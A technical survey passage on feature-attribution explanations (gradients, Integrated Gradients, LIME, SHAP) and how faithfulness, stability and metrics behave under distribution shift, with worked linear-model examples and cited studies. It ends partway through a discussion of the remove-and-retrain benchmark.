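# Faithfulness, stability and sparsity of feature-attribution explanations under distribution shift

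## Feature attributions and the distributions they depend on

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. The features might be the entries on a loan application, the words of an email or the pixels of an image. A model f maps an input x with d features to a number f(x), such as the probability that a borrower will default, and the attribution is a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d) with one score per feature. In most methods, a feature's score is positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can use this list to judge whether to trust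 the model.

For a linear model f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, the natural score for feature i is βᵢxᵢ, the amount that its term adds to the sum. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) that this score implicitly compares the feature's value with zero, which may mean nothing in particular. They describe a model that takes height, weight and gender. Coding men as 0 gives a man's gender a score of 0, while coding men as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model gives the same man's gender a score of −10. A feature's contribution is therefore always relative to some reference, and much of the effect of distribution shift on attributions depends on what that reference is.

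### Four ways to compute an attribution

Neural networks and large tree ensembles have too many parameters for anyone to read feature-attribution scores directly from the coefficients, so researchers have built general methods for computing these scores.

The simplest feature-attribution method is the plain gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel and used its magnitude as the pixel's importance. The derivative is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. One backward pass yields all the derivatives, and the calculation needs only the model and the image. But the gradient can miss features that matter. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function with a single input that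 rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns no importance to the function's only feature.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

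φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Many papers call this property efficiency; Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of x by switching random subsets of features off, runs the model on each copy, and weights each copy by its closeness to x. It then fits a linear model to the results, with a cap on the number of features, and uses the coefficients as the scores. According to *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), LIME switches off a patch of an image by replacing it with a default such as grey, and switches off a tabular feature by drawing a substitute from a distribution that depends on the value being replaced.

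SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The features play the part of the team. For every subset S of features, a function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. Feature i's score is the average amount by which v rises when i joins:

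φᵢ = Σ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that exclude feature i, and the weights make it an average over every order in which the features could be added. SHAP scores also satisfy efficiency, which means they sum to f(x) minus the model's average output over some reference data.

Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so v needs a rule for filling them in. Independent removal, which many papers call marginal, uses values from reference rows regardless of the known features. Conditional removal draws only values that fit the known features, so for a tall person it fills in weights that tall people have. Covert and colleagues report that the SHAP software uses independent removal by default, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional removal as the standard in Shapley-based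 explanation. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "SHAP" alone which of the two an analyst used.

Two methods can disagree even when they share a reference. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Such conflicts are common. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want authors to report them along with the scores.

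### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the data on which people use the model and ask for explanations. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a parked car stays the same.

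In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, so the same input calls for a different label. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, which vary by region. A translation system that learned the right word in one place may produce the wrong one in another. Definitions of concept shift differ slightly. The 2025 paper on out-of-distribution detection reserves the term for cases in which the inputs stay the same, whereas the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to any change in p(y|x), the probability of a label given an input.

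An attribution of a prediction depends on the model, the input and, for most methods, some reference data, none of which requires a label. A pure concept shift can therefore make a fixed model wrong without changing any attribution scores, and those scores may still describe the model accurately. They then change only when someone retrains the model. A few methods in Covert and colleagues' catalogue instead attribute the model's loss, which depends on the true label, so their scores can change immediately. A covariate shift affects attributions immediately because it changes which inputs people need to have explained.

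### P, Q and R

The training distribution P affects attributions through the model f, since different training data would have produced a different f. The inputs come from Q. A third distribution, the reference distribution R, supplies values for the features that a method treats as missing.

SHAP uses R in every term v(S), and LIME uses it to replace switched-off features. Integrated Gradients uses it through the baseline, which amounts to an R with all its weight on one point. The plain gradient does not use R.

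Analysts commonly fill R with training rows by default, so the choice is easy to overlook. *RelShap* (2026) observes that the reference then comes from the training set even though the explanations are for test inputs. It holds that choosing between the training rows and the full dataset hardly matters when the two are alike, but that problems arise when the reference has shifted substantially from the training distribution. This is reasonable for stable data, and *RelShap* explicitly leaves large shifts out of scope. Once Q has shifted away from P, the analyst has to decide whether R should follow P or Q.

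No formula can determine the reference distribution R, because choosing it is part of defining the question. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mortality-risk model with a reference made up of older men. The scores then explain why one older man's risk differs from that of older men in general, not why it differs from everyone's. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that different reference distributions define different target Shapley values. Two analysts with different references are therefore estimating different quantities, and more computing time will not reconcile their estimates.

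Even a fresh sample from the same R can change the attributions. Hwang and colleagues describe a model that denies a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account and credit history highest. Their experiments used 100 reference rows per run. They do not attribute all such variation to the choice of rows, because SHAP also samples subsets of features at random and their seeds did not fully control that step.

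P and R often change together, which makes experiments hard to interpret. *VARSHAP* (2025) compares two artificial patient datasets that differ only in how the outcome depends on the features in one group, group C. For a patient far from group C, the SHAP scores changed considerably between the datasets, while the LIME scores stayed consistent. *VARSHAP* attributes the difference to SHAP's reliance on the overall data distribution. That explanation fits the way R works, but each dataset had its own neural network, so some of the change could have come through the model instead.

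### One model, one input, two explanations

The model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ isolates the effect of R and is small enough to work out by hand. It also receives a third feature, x₃, but ignores it. The output to explain is 3, at x = (1, 1, 1).

Write wᵢ for the coefficient of feature i and mᵢ for its mean under R. With independent removal, an unknown feature contributes wᵢmᵢ to the expected output and a known one contributes wᵢxᵢ. Adding feature i to the known features therefore changes v by wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), whichever features were already there. The average of identical amounts is that same amount, so

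φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

which is the formula that Lundberg and Lee give for linear models. Only the means of R appear in it. This is special to linear models: *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that a single average baseline gives the same scores as an average over many baselines for them, but not in general.

For the same model and input, the scores are (2, 1, 0) when the reference means are (0, 0, 0), and (0, 1, 0) when they are (1, 0, 0). The first feature has twice the weight of the second, but it scores 0 in the latter case because its value of 1 equals the reference mean. Both sets of scores pass the efficiency check, since the first sums to 3 − 0 and the second to 3 − 2.

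| Method | What stands in for a missing feature | Scores, reference means (0, 0, 0) | Scores, reference means (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Nothing | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | A baseline at the reference means | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| LIME | Default values at the reference means | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| SHAP, independent removal | Values from reference rows | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

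The LIME row assumes a linear fit with an intercept and no cap on the number of features; the altered copies then lie exactly on a linear function, which the fit recovers. The gradient does not depend on R. For this model it is (2, 1, 0) at every input, whether x₁ is 1 or 100, so it describes the model's slope but not how unusual the particular case is.

Suppose that the training data had means of (0, 0, 0) and that a covariate shift has since raised the mean of the first feature to 1. An analyst who keeps the training rows as the reference reports attributions of (2, 1, 0), while a colleague who uses current data reports (0, 1, 0). Both are correct. The analyst's attributions explain why this output differs from the typical output on the training data, and the colleague's explain why it differs from the typical output today.

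With conditional removal, the scores depend on the correlations in R as well as the means. Suppose that x₂ and x₃ always take the same value in R, that x₁ is independent of them, and that all means are zero. Learning x₃ then reveals x₂, so the two features split the credit and the scores become (2, ½, ½). The model ignores x₃, yet x₃ gets the same score as x₂. Chen and colleagues mention a real case, a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure.

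Whether sharing credit among correlated features is a defect depends on the purpose of the explanation. Shared credit can expose a model that relies on a protected characteristic through features correlated with it. An engineer debugging the model wants to know which inputs it actually uses in its computation. Removing features independently shows this, but it feeds the model unrealistic combinations of values.

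### Three properties and their many names

Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects the model's behaviour, whether or not the model's predictions are correct. Stability is how little the attribution changes after a small change to the input under a fixed model (input stability) or after retraining the model with little else changed (retraining stability). Sparsity is how concentrated the attribution is on a few features. In the worked example, (0, 1, 0) is sparser than (2, 1, 0) only because the reference changed.

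Papers name these properties inconsistently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that one paper may call a property robustness while another calls it stability or even fidelity, a word that elsewhere means faithfulness. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses three words for input stability in one definition. Its metric, Max Sensitivity, captures "worst-case instability", and a low value indicates robustness. Sundararajan and colleagues, by contrast, use sensitivity for a desirable property, the axiom that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

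"Stability" also has a second meaning. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, keep the features that an explanation selects, mask the rest, and then restore a few of the masked ones. They call the explanation stable if the model's prediction stays the same. Because the attribution stays fixed, this test is closer to a test of faithfulness. "Robustness" can also refer to the network itself, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) proposes a metric meant to distinguish a wrong explanation from an accurate explanation of a poorly trained model. Sparsity is often reported as its opposite, complexity, so a low complexity score means a sparse attribution.

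## What faithfulness means and how it is scored

A faithful attribution reflects how the model behaves on a particular input, including its mistakes. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, a faithful attribution gives the postcode a high score, even if postcodes are unrelated to repayment.

### Plausibility, accuracy and truth about the data

An explanation can convince people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility and warn against confusing it with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

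An explanation that helps users perform better isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the content-word highlights more and so make better decisions, but the highlights have no connection to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests. They also exclude human annotations of the "right" evidence, because annotators mark what the model ought to use, and a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a correct one.

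*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measured both qualities on text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. On movie reviews, it compared LIME with attention weights, which determine how much each word counts in a network's computation. Attention agreed better with the human markings, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But LIME was more faithful, as measured by deleting the words each method ranked highest. This lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average for LIME and 0.129 for attention.

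Faithfulness to a model also differs from truth about the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model explained 92% of the variance in those outputs but only 67% of the variance in the actual costs. The network itself explained 87% of the variance in costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%, so it would have been a better guide to them than the one fitted to the network. A model fitted to a network copies the network's errors along with what the network has learned.

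Faithfulness comes in degrees. Because an explanation simplifies the model, Jacovi and Goldberg expect explanations from any method to misrepresent the model on some input. They ask for graded measures for judging when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

### Surrogate fidelity

Some explanations are themselves small models, such as a linear formula or a short decision tree, that stand in for the black box. The obvious test is to run both on the same inputs and compare. For a classifier f, a surrogate E and inputs drawn from a distribution D,

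fidelity = P_{x∼D}[E(x) = f(x)]

When the outputs are numbers, an expected loss E_{x∼D}[ℓ(E(x), f(x))] replaces the agreement rate, and lower is better. Eshbaugh's 92% is a rescaled squared loss.

Surrogate fidelity measures how often a surrogate's outputs match the black box's, so a surrogate can score perfectly while using different features. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) describe a black box that outputs 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0 and a surrogate that outputs 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0. If the two features always take the same value, the surrogate has perfect fidelity, although it uses a feature that the black box ignores. If the features become independent, and each is at least 0 half the time, agreement falls to 50%.

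Attribution metrics test the reasons for a prediction more directly, by changing some input features and checking whether the model's output changes as the attribution implies.

### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

One way to read an attribution is as a forecast of how much the output will move when the features move. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this reading into a score. Let I be a random perturbation, a vector to subtract from the input. Then

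INFD(φ) = E_I[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The term Iᵀφ is the change that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them. A score of zero means the attribution predicted every change correctly.

The analyst chooses the distribution of I, and this choice largely determines which method wins. For a given distribution, the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is

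φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

provided that the inverse exists. This is a least-squares regression of the output changes on the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues show that several known methods are the optimum for some choice of I. Tiny changes to one feature at a time give the plain gradient. Setting one feature at a time to zero gives occlusion, a method that scores each feature by the drop that its removal causes. Removing random groups of features, with the right weight on each group size, gives the Shapley value. A finding that SHAP has the lowest infidelity may therefore say as much about the perturbations as about SHAP.

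The formula also multiplies each score by the size of the change, so each score must be an effect per unit of change, as a gradient is. SHAP and Integrated Gradients instead give each feature's total contribution. For a model with the term 2x₁, an input of x₁ = 3 and a baseline of zero, both give the first feature a score of 6. The formula multiplies that 6 by 3 and predicts a drop of 18 when the feature is removed, but the true drop is 6. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from the baseline corrects this. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of score separately.

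Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, make a looser demand. They take subsets S of a fixed size, set the features in each subset to a baseline, and compute

μ_F = corr_S(Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline))

This faithfulness correlation is high when subsets with higher total scores also produce larger drops in output. The scores need not equal the drops, so multiplying every score by ten does not change the correlation. An input with only 30 features has 142,506 subsets of five. Bhatt and colleagues estimate the correlation from a random sample of subsets and caution that the estimate may be inaccurate.

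### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A reader who sees a highlighted passage is more likely to take it as a claim about which words mattered than as a numerical forecast. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for such selections. Write r for the selected features and f for the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full input:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

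High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the selected features were removed, whereas low sufficiency is good because it means those features alone kept the confidence high. In an example from DeYoung and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question with "forest". Deleting the highlighted words should make the model less confident in that answer, and the highlighted words alone should be enough to produce it.

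To apply these scores to an attribution, an analyst selects the k features with the highest attribution values. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average length of the human-marked passages in each dataset. They also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so the result did not depend on a single cut-off. Either way, only the ranking of the features affects the result.

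These scores mean little without a random baseline. On the movie reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, about three times the 0.058 for randomly chosen words. On a dataset of clinical trial articles, where the model predicted poorly, LIME scored 0.006 and random words −0.001. The difference between LIME's two scores reflects the two models more than it reflects LIME.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both still in use. *CID* (2025), for example, uses them to compare its new attribution method with SHAP and LIME. But deleting features can produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data, which makes any drop harder to interpret.

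### The worked example, scored four ways

The model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ at x = (1, 1, 1) shows how the scores differ. Its output is 3, and setting x₁, x₂ or x₃ alone to a baseline of zero lowers the output by 2, 1 or 0 respectively. Every feature is one unit from the baseline, so the problem of units does not arise. The table gives the scores for four attributions. The first two metrics use single-feature removals, and the last two use the top-ranked feature.

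| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Top-1 comprehensiveness (high is good) | Top-1 sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B = (3, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 0.87 | 2 | 1 |
| C = (4, 2, 0) | 5/3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D = (1.4, 1.6, 0) | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |

A predicts every drop exactly. B gives all the credit to the first feature, so its predictions are wrong by 1, 1 and 0, and its mean squared error is 2/3. A and B have the same top-1 comprehensiveness because both rank the first feature highest, and removing it causes a drop of 2. Raising k to two does not reliably distinguish them. A's comprehensiveness is then 3, while B's is 3 or 2, depending on how the software breaks the tie between its other two features.

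The metrics conflict in the last two rows. C doubles every score in A. It has perfect correlation but the worst infidelity in the table, so these two metrics rank B and C in opposite orders. D's forecasts are closer than B's, so infidelity ranks D above B, but D puts the wrong feature first, so the other three metrics rank B above D. B and D both satisfy efficiency because each set of scores sums to 3, so checking the sum would not distinguish them.

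The baseline used for removal also has to match the reference used to compute the attribution. With reference means of (1, 0, 0), SHAP gives this input the scores (0, 1, 0). If the test also resets the first feature to 1, removing that feature changes nothing and the drops are 0, 1 and 0. The SHAP scores then have a correlation of 1 with the drops, and attribution A has a correlation of 0. With a baseline of zero, A has a correlation of 1 and the SHAP scores have a correlation of 0. In each case, the correlation of 0 means only that the test and the attribution used different references.

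### How the metrics can reverse each other

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the metrics rank two explanations in opposite order of faithfulness. They use one small model to prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

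The model has four on-off features and a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off the first, second, third or fourth feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features left on, the score is 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. Three attributions then compete, each selecting its top two features:

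| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each metric. The first attribution matches the single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1, while keeping only the second and third features leaves 7. Removing the third and fourth features lowers the score the most, also to 1.

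The model is well behaved, in that switching a feature on never lowers the score and dividing the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities that a classifier could output. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict because the features interact. In an additive model, the drop from removing the selected features and the drop from keeping only them sum to the same total for every selection, provided both tests use the same baseline, so the two metrics rank all selections of a given size identically. Infidelity can still disagree with both, as B and D show for a linear model.

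### The faithfulness functional

To locate these differences, Shanklin and colleagues write metrics in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

Faith(e; x) = A_{ω∼ν}[ℓ(ω)]

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs to compare with x. The assessment rule ℓ defines what counts as a favourable response by the model to each comparison ω. The aggregation rule A combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. The metrics above fit this form as follows, with signs reversed where necessary so that a higher score always means a more faithful explanation.

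| Metric | Comparisons (ν) | Assessment (ℓ) | Aggregation (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations of x | Minus the squared gap between predicted and actual change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets of fixed size, set to baseline | The actual drop, paired with the subset's total score | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | x without the selected features | The drop in the model's score | Mean of one value |
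| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | Minus the drop in the model's score | Mean of one value |

Infidelity applies the same perturbations whatever the attribution, and measures how well the attribution predicts the resulting changes in the model's output. In comprehensiveness, the explanation determines which features are removed, and the score is the resulting drop in the model's output, calculated the same way for every explanation.

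Shanklin and colleagues rebuild eight metrics this way and require each reconstruction to rank every pair of explanations as the original metric does. They also restrict what each part may use. The assessment, for instance, may use the model only through its scores on the original and altered inputs. Their scope is feature attributions and selected features for a single prediction, so it excludes surrogate fidelity.

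Some of the eight metrics are closely related. One perturbs the features that an attribution ranks highest and gives a better score for large changes in the output, whether up or down. Another perturbs the remaining features in the same way and gives a worse score for large changes.

### One unfinished requirement or faulty metrics

Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for the disagreement: people might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but fill in its details differently, or agree on the quantity but measure it with different amounts of error. They favour the second explanation and describe faithfulness as a single relation between explanation and model that the general definition does not fully specify.

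Their argument starts from the fact that accuracy needs a definite claim to test, and an attribution vector does not come with one. A user can read it as a forecast of output changes, as a ranking, or as a selection of a few important features. A highlighted passage can mean that the prediction depended on those words or that those words would have sufficed. Once somebody settles the intended claim, the matching metric gives a definite answer. On this view, the purpose of the explanation should determine the metric, and it is a mistake to ask which metric is correct in general. They apply this to the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

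Measurement error cannot explain the four-feature example, because every score in it is exact. The case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker, because the functional admits only metrics that judge explanations by the model's outputs, as all eight do. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "true reasoning process", which suggests a stricter standard than matching outputs, and someone who holds that standard could reject all eight metrics. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a standard is possible and limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation and metric they studied.

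Other researchers blame the metrics. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who in a 2025 study judged some metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues, who doubted whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) supports this harsher view. It describes an add-on that raises comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving the explanations. On the clinical trial articles, the add-on raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score stayed at 58.2. That is about four times the 0.16 that LIME scored without the add-on.

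The altered system does lose confidence when words are deleted, so the drop behind the 0.65 is real. But deleting random words produces the same result, so the drop doesn't show that the prediction was based on the deleted words. Choosing a different purpose for the explanation would not fix this.

The two views answer different questions, and the evidence partly supports both. The four-feature model shows that opposite rankings do not by themselves prove that a metric is broken. Two metrics can also agree because an add-on inflates both scores, so agreement is not proof that either one works. An analyst has to decide which claim the explanation should express, then check separately that the metric can detect a bad explanation of that kind.

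### Scoring without labels

None of these formulas contains the true label y. Each needs the model, some inputs and the explanation, plus a rule for perturbing or removing features if the metric requires one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the class the model predicted, whether or not it was right. DeYoung and colleagues used human annotations to choose k, but a fixed percentage of the words can be used instead. Sarpong and Commey contrast such metrics with those that check whether the top-scoring pixels fall inside a box drawn by a person. These box-based metrics need annotations and mix plausibility with faithfulness.

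After a distribution shift, new inputs usually arrive long before their labels. Measuring faithfulness doesn't require labels, so an analyst can do it on the test distribution Q before accuracy is known. For a fixed model, though, a pure concept shift changes neither the attributions nor their faithfulness scores.

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) define faithfulness relative to the test distribution. Their consistency score is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. To estimate it from unlabelled data, they take each sampled input, find the other sampled inputs with the same explanation, and record the share that get the same prediction. Their sufficiency score, which differs from DeYoung and colleagues' score of the same name, is the probability that an input to which the stated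 explanation applies gets the same prediction as the input being explained.

The method needs explanations that repeat across inputs. SHAP has perfect consistency in theory, because identical scores add up to identical outputs. But on a census dataset the estimate was 0.02, because hardly any two people had exactly the same scores. Keeping only the signs of the top five features raised the estimate to 0.89. Explanations with many possible forms also require large samples. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as its own explanation, the true consistency was 1, but the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 inputs.

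Dasgupta and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness again wherever people use the system. An explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably leave out marsupials in North America, but the same omission would make it unfaithful in Australia. A sample of unlabelled Australian photographs would be enough to detect this.

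## Scoring faithfulness when removing features creates unfamiliar inputs

Most faithfulness metrics create a distribution shift of their own. They test whether a feature matters by running the model without it, and a photograph full of grey squares or a sentence with half its words missing is unlike the model's training data. This shift occurs even when the test distribution Q is identical to the training distribution P.

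### How removal changes the input

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53% accuracy. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, but the original network could not use it.

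The errors can also lean towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out patches away from the tumour changed the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Researchers call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class:

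bias(f) = D_KL(class frequencies on masked inputs ‖ class frequencies on intact inputs)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when the two sets of frequencies are the same. If a model predicts "healthy" for half of the intact scans and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of flips in each direction, do not affect this measure.

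SHAP and LIME also compute attributions from masked inputs, so the same bias can affect both an attribution and the metric that evaluates it. An attribution may therefore score well because it accurately describes how the model reacts to black patches.

How features are removed can change which attribution method ranks highest. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 methods by deletion, a metric that replaces pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the model's score falls. The ranking depended heavily on whether they replaced pixels with a fixed value, added noise or shuffled part of the image.

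Even for a linear model, the attribution method that scores best can depend on how features are removed. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, while adding random noise with a mean of ½ changes it by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the feature's value. Picard and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients achieves the best possible deletion score when features are set to zero, while the plain gradient does so when the noise is added.

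Ideally, a baseline would remove information while keeping the image realistic. Among the baselines that Picard and colleagues tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Filling the gaps with an inpainting model, which generates plausible content, did not solve the problem. Many baselines also weren't neutral, since the classifier often confidently predicted some class for an image containing only the baseline.

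### Two arguments about what goes wrong

Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall in the score has two possible causes:

1. Machine-learning models depend on the training and test data coming from similar distributions.
2. Inputs with removed features come from a different distribution.
3. The model may therefore do worse because the input is unfamiliar, even if the removed features contained no useful information.
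4. So a fall in the score does not by itself show that the removed features were informative.

The ImageNet experiment supports the third step. Random removal took away little of the information needed for classification, yet the original network's accuracy collapsed.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that the altered inputs are unfamiliar but deny that the cause is ambiguous. In a test of one trained model, only the input changes, so replacing the features caused the fall. The model might well have answered differently if its training data had included such inputs, but it would then have been a different model. They give another reason to avoid unfamiliar inputs:

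1. People expect a feature attribution to reflect what the model has learned from data about which features count for or against a decision.
2. The training data do not determine the model's output on inputs unlike them. That output depends heavily on the random seed and on the model prior, meaning the tendencies built into the model by its design and training settings.
3. Attributions and metrics based on removal use these outputs.
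4. They therefore tell people something other than what people expect to learn.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

One example is BERT, a language model, trained on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, an analyst replaces the word with a placeholder called MASK and records the change in the output. Since the input is only one word long, every explanation compares the model's output for that word with the same value, f(MASK), which is its output for the placeholder. But MASK never occurs in the dictionary, so the model cannot have learned the value of f(MASK) from it.

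Suppose two models with different random seeds both give "excellent" a 95% probability of being positive. If f(MASK) is 0.5 for one model and 0.9 for the other, the word gets a score of 0.45 from the first and 0.05 from the second. The scores can differ this much even if the models agree on every word in the dictionary.

Hase and colleagues are right that replacing "excellent" with MASK caused the change in the output. But the replacement both removes a word and inserts a symbol that has its own effect on the model, and a single comparison cannot separate the two effects. Some of the ambiguity that Hooker and colleagues describe therefore remains even for one fixed model.

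The premise about people's expectations is also questionable. Hase and colleagues suggest it only about typical users, and some users want something else. For example, an engineer whose camera may develop dead pixels needs to know how the model responds to missing pixels, regardless of whether that response comes from the data or the seed.

The two arguments nevertheless lead to similar remedies. If the problem is that the model wasn't trained on incomplete inputs, developers can add them to the training data, or evaluators can make the altered inputs look more like ordinary ones.

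### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring t% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues repeated the procedure for several values of t, trained five networks for each condition and compared every method with a random ranking.

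"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. The test ranking put the 12 uninformative features first, the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone.

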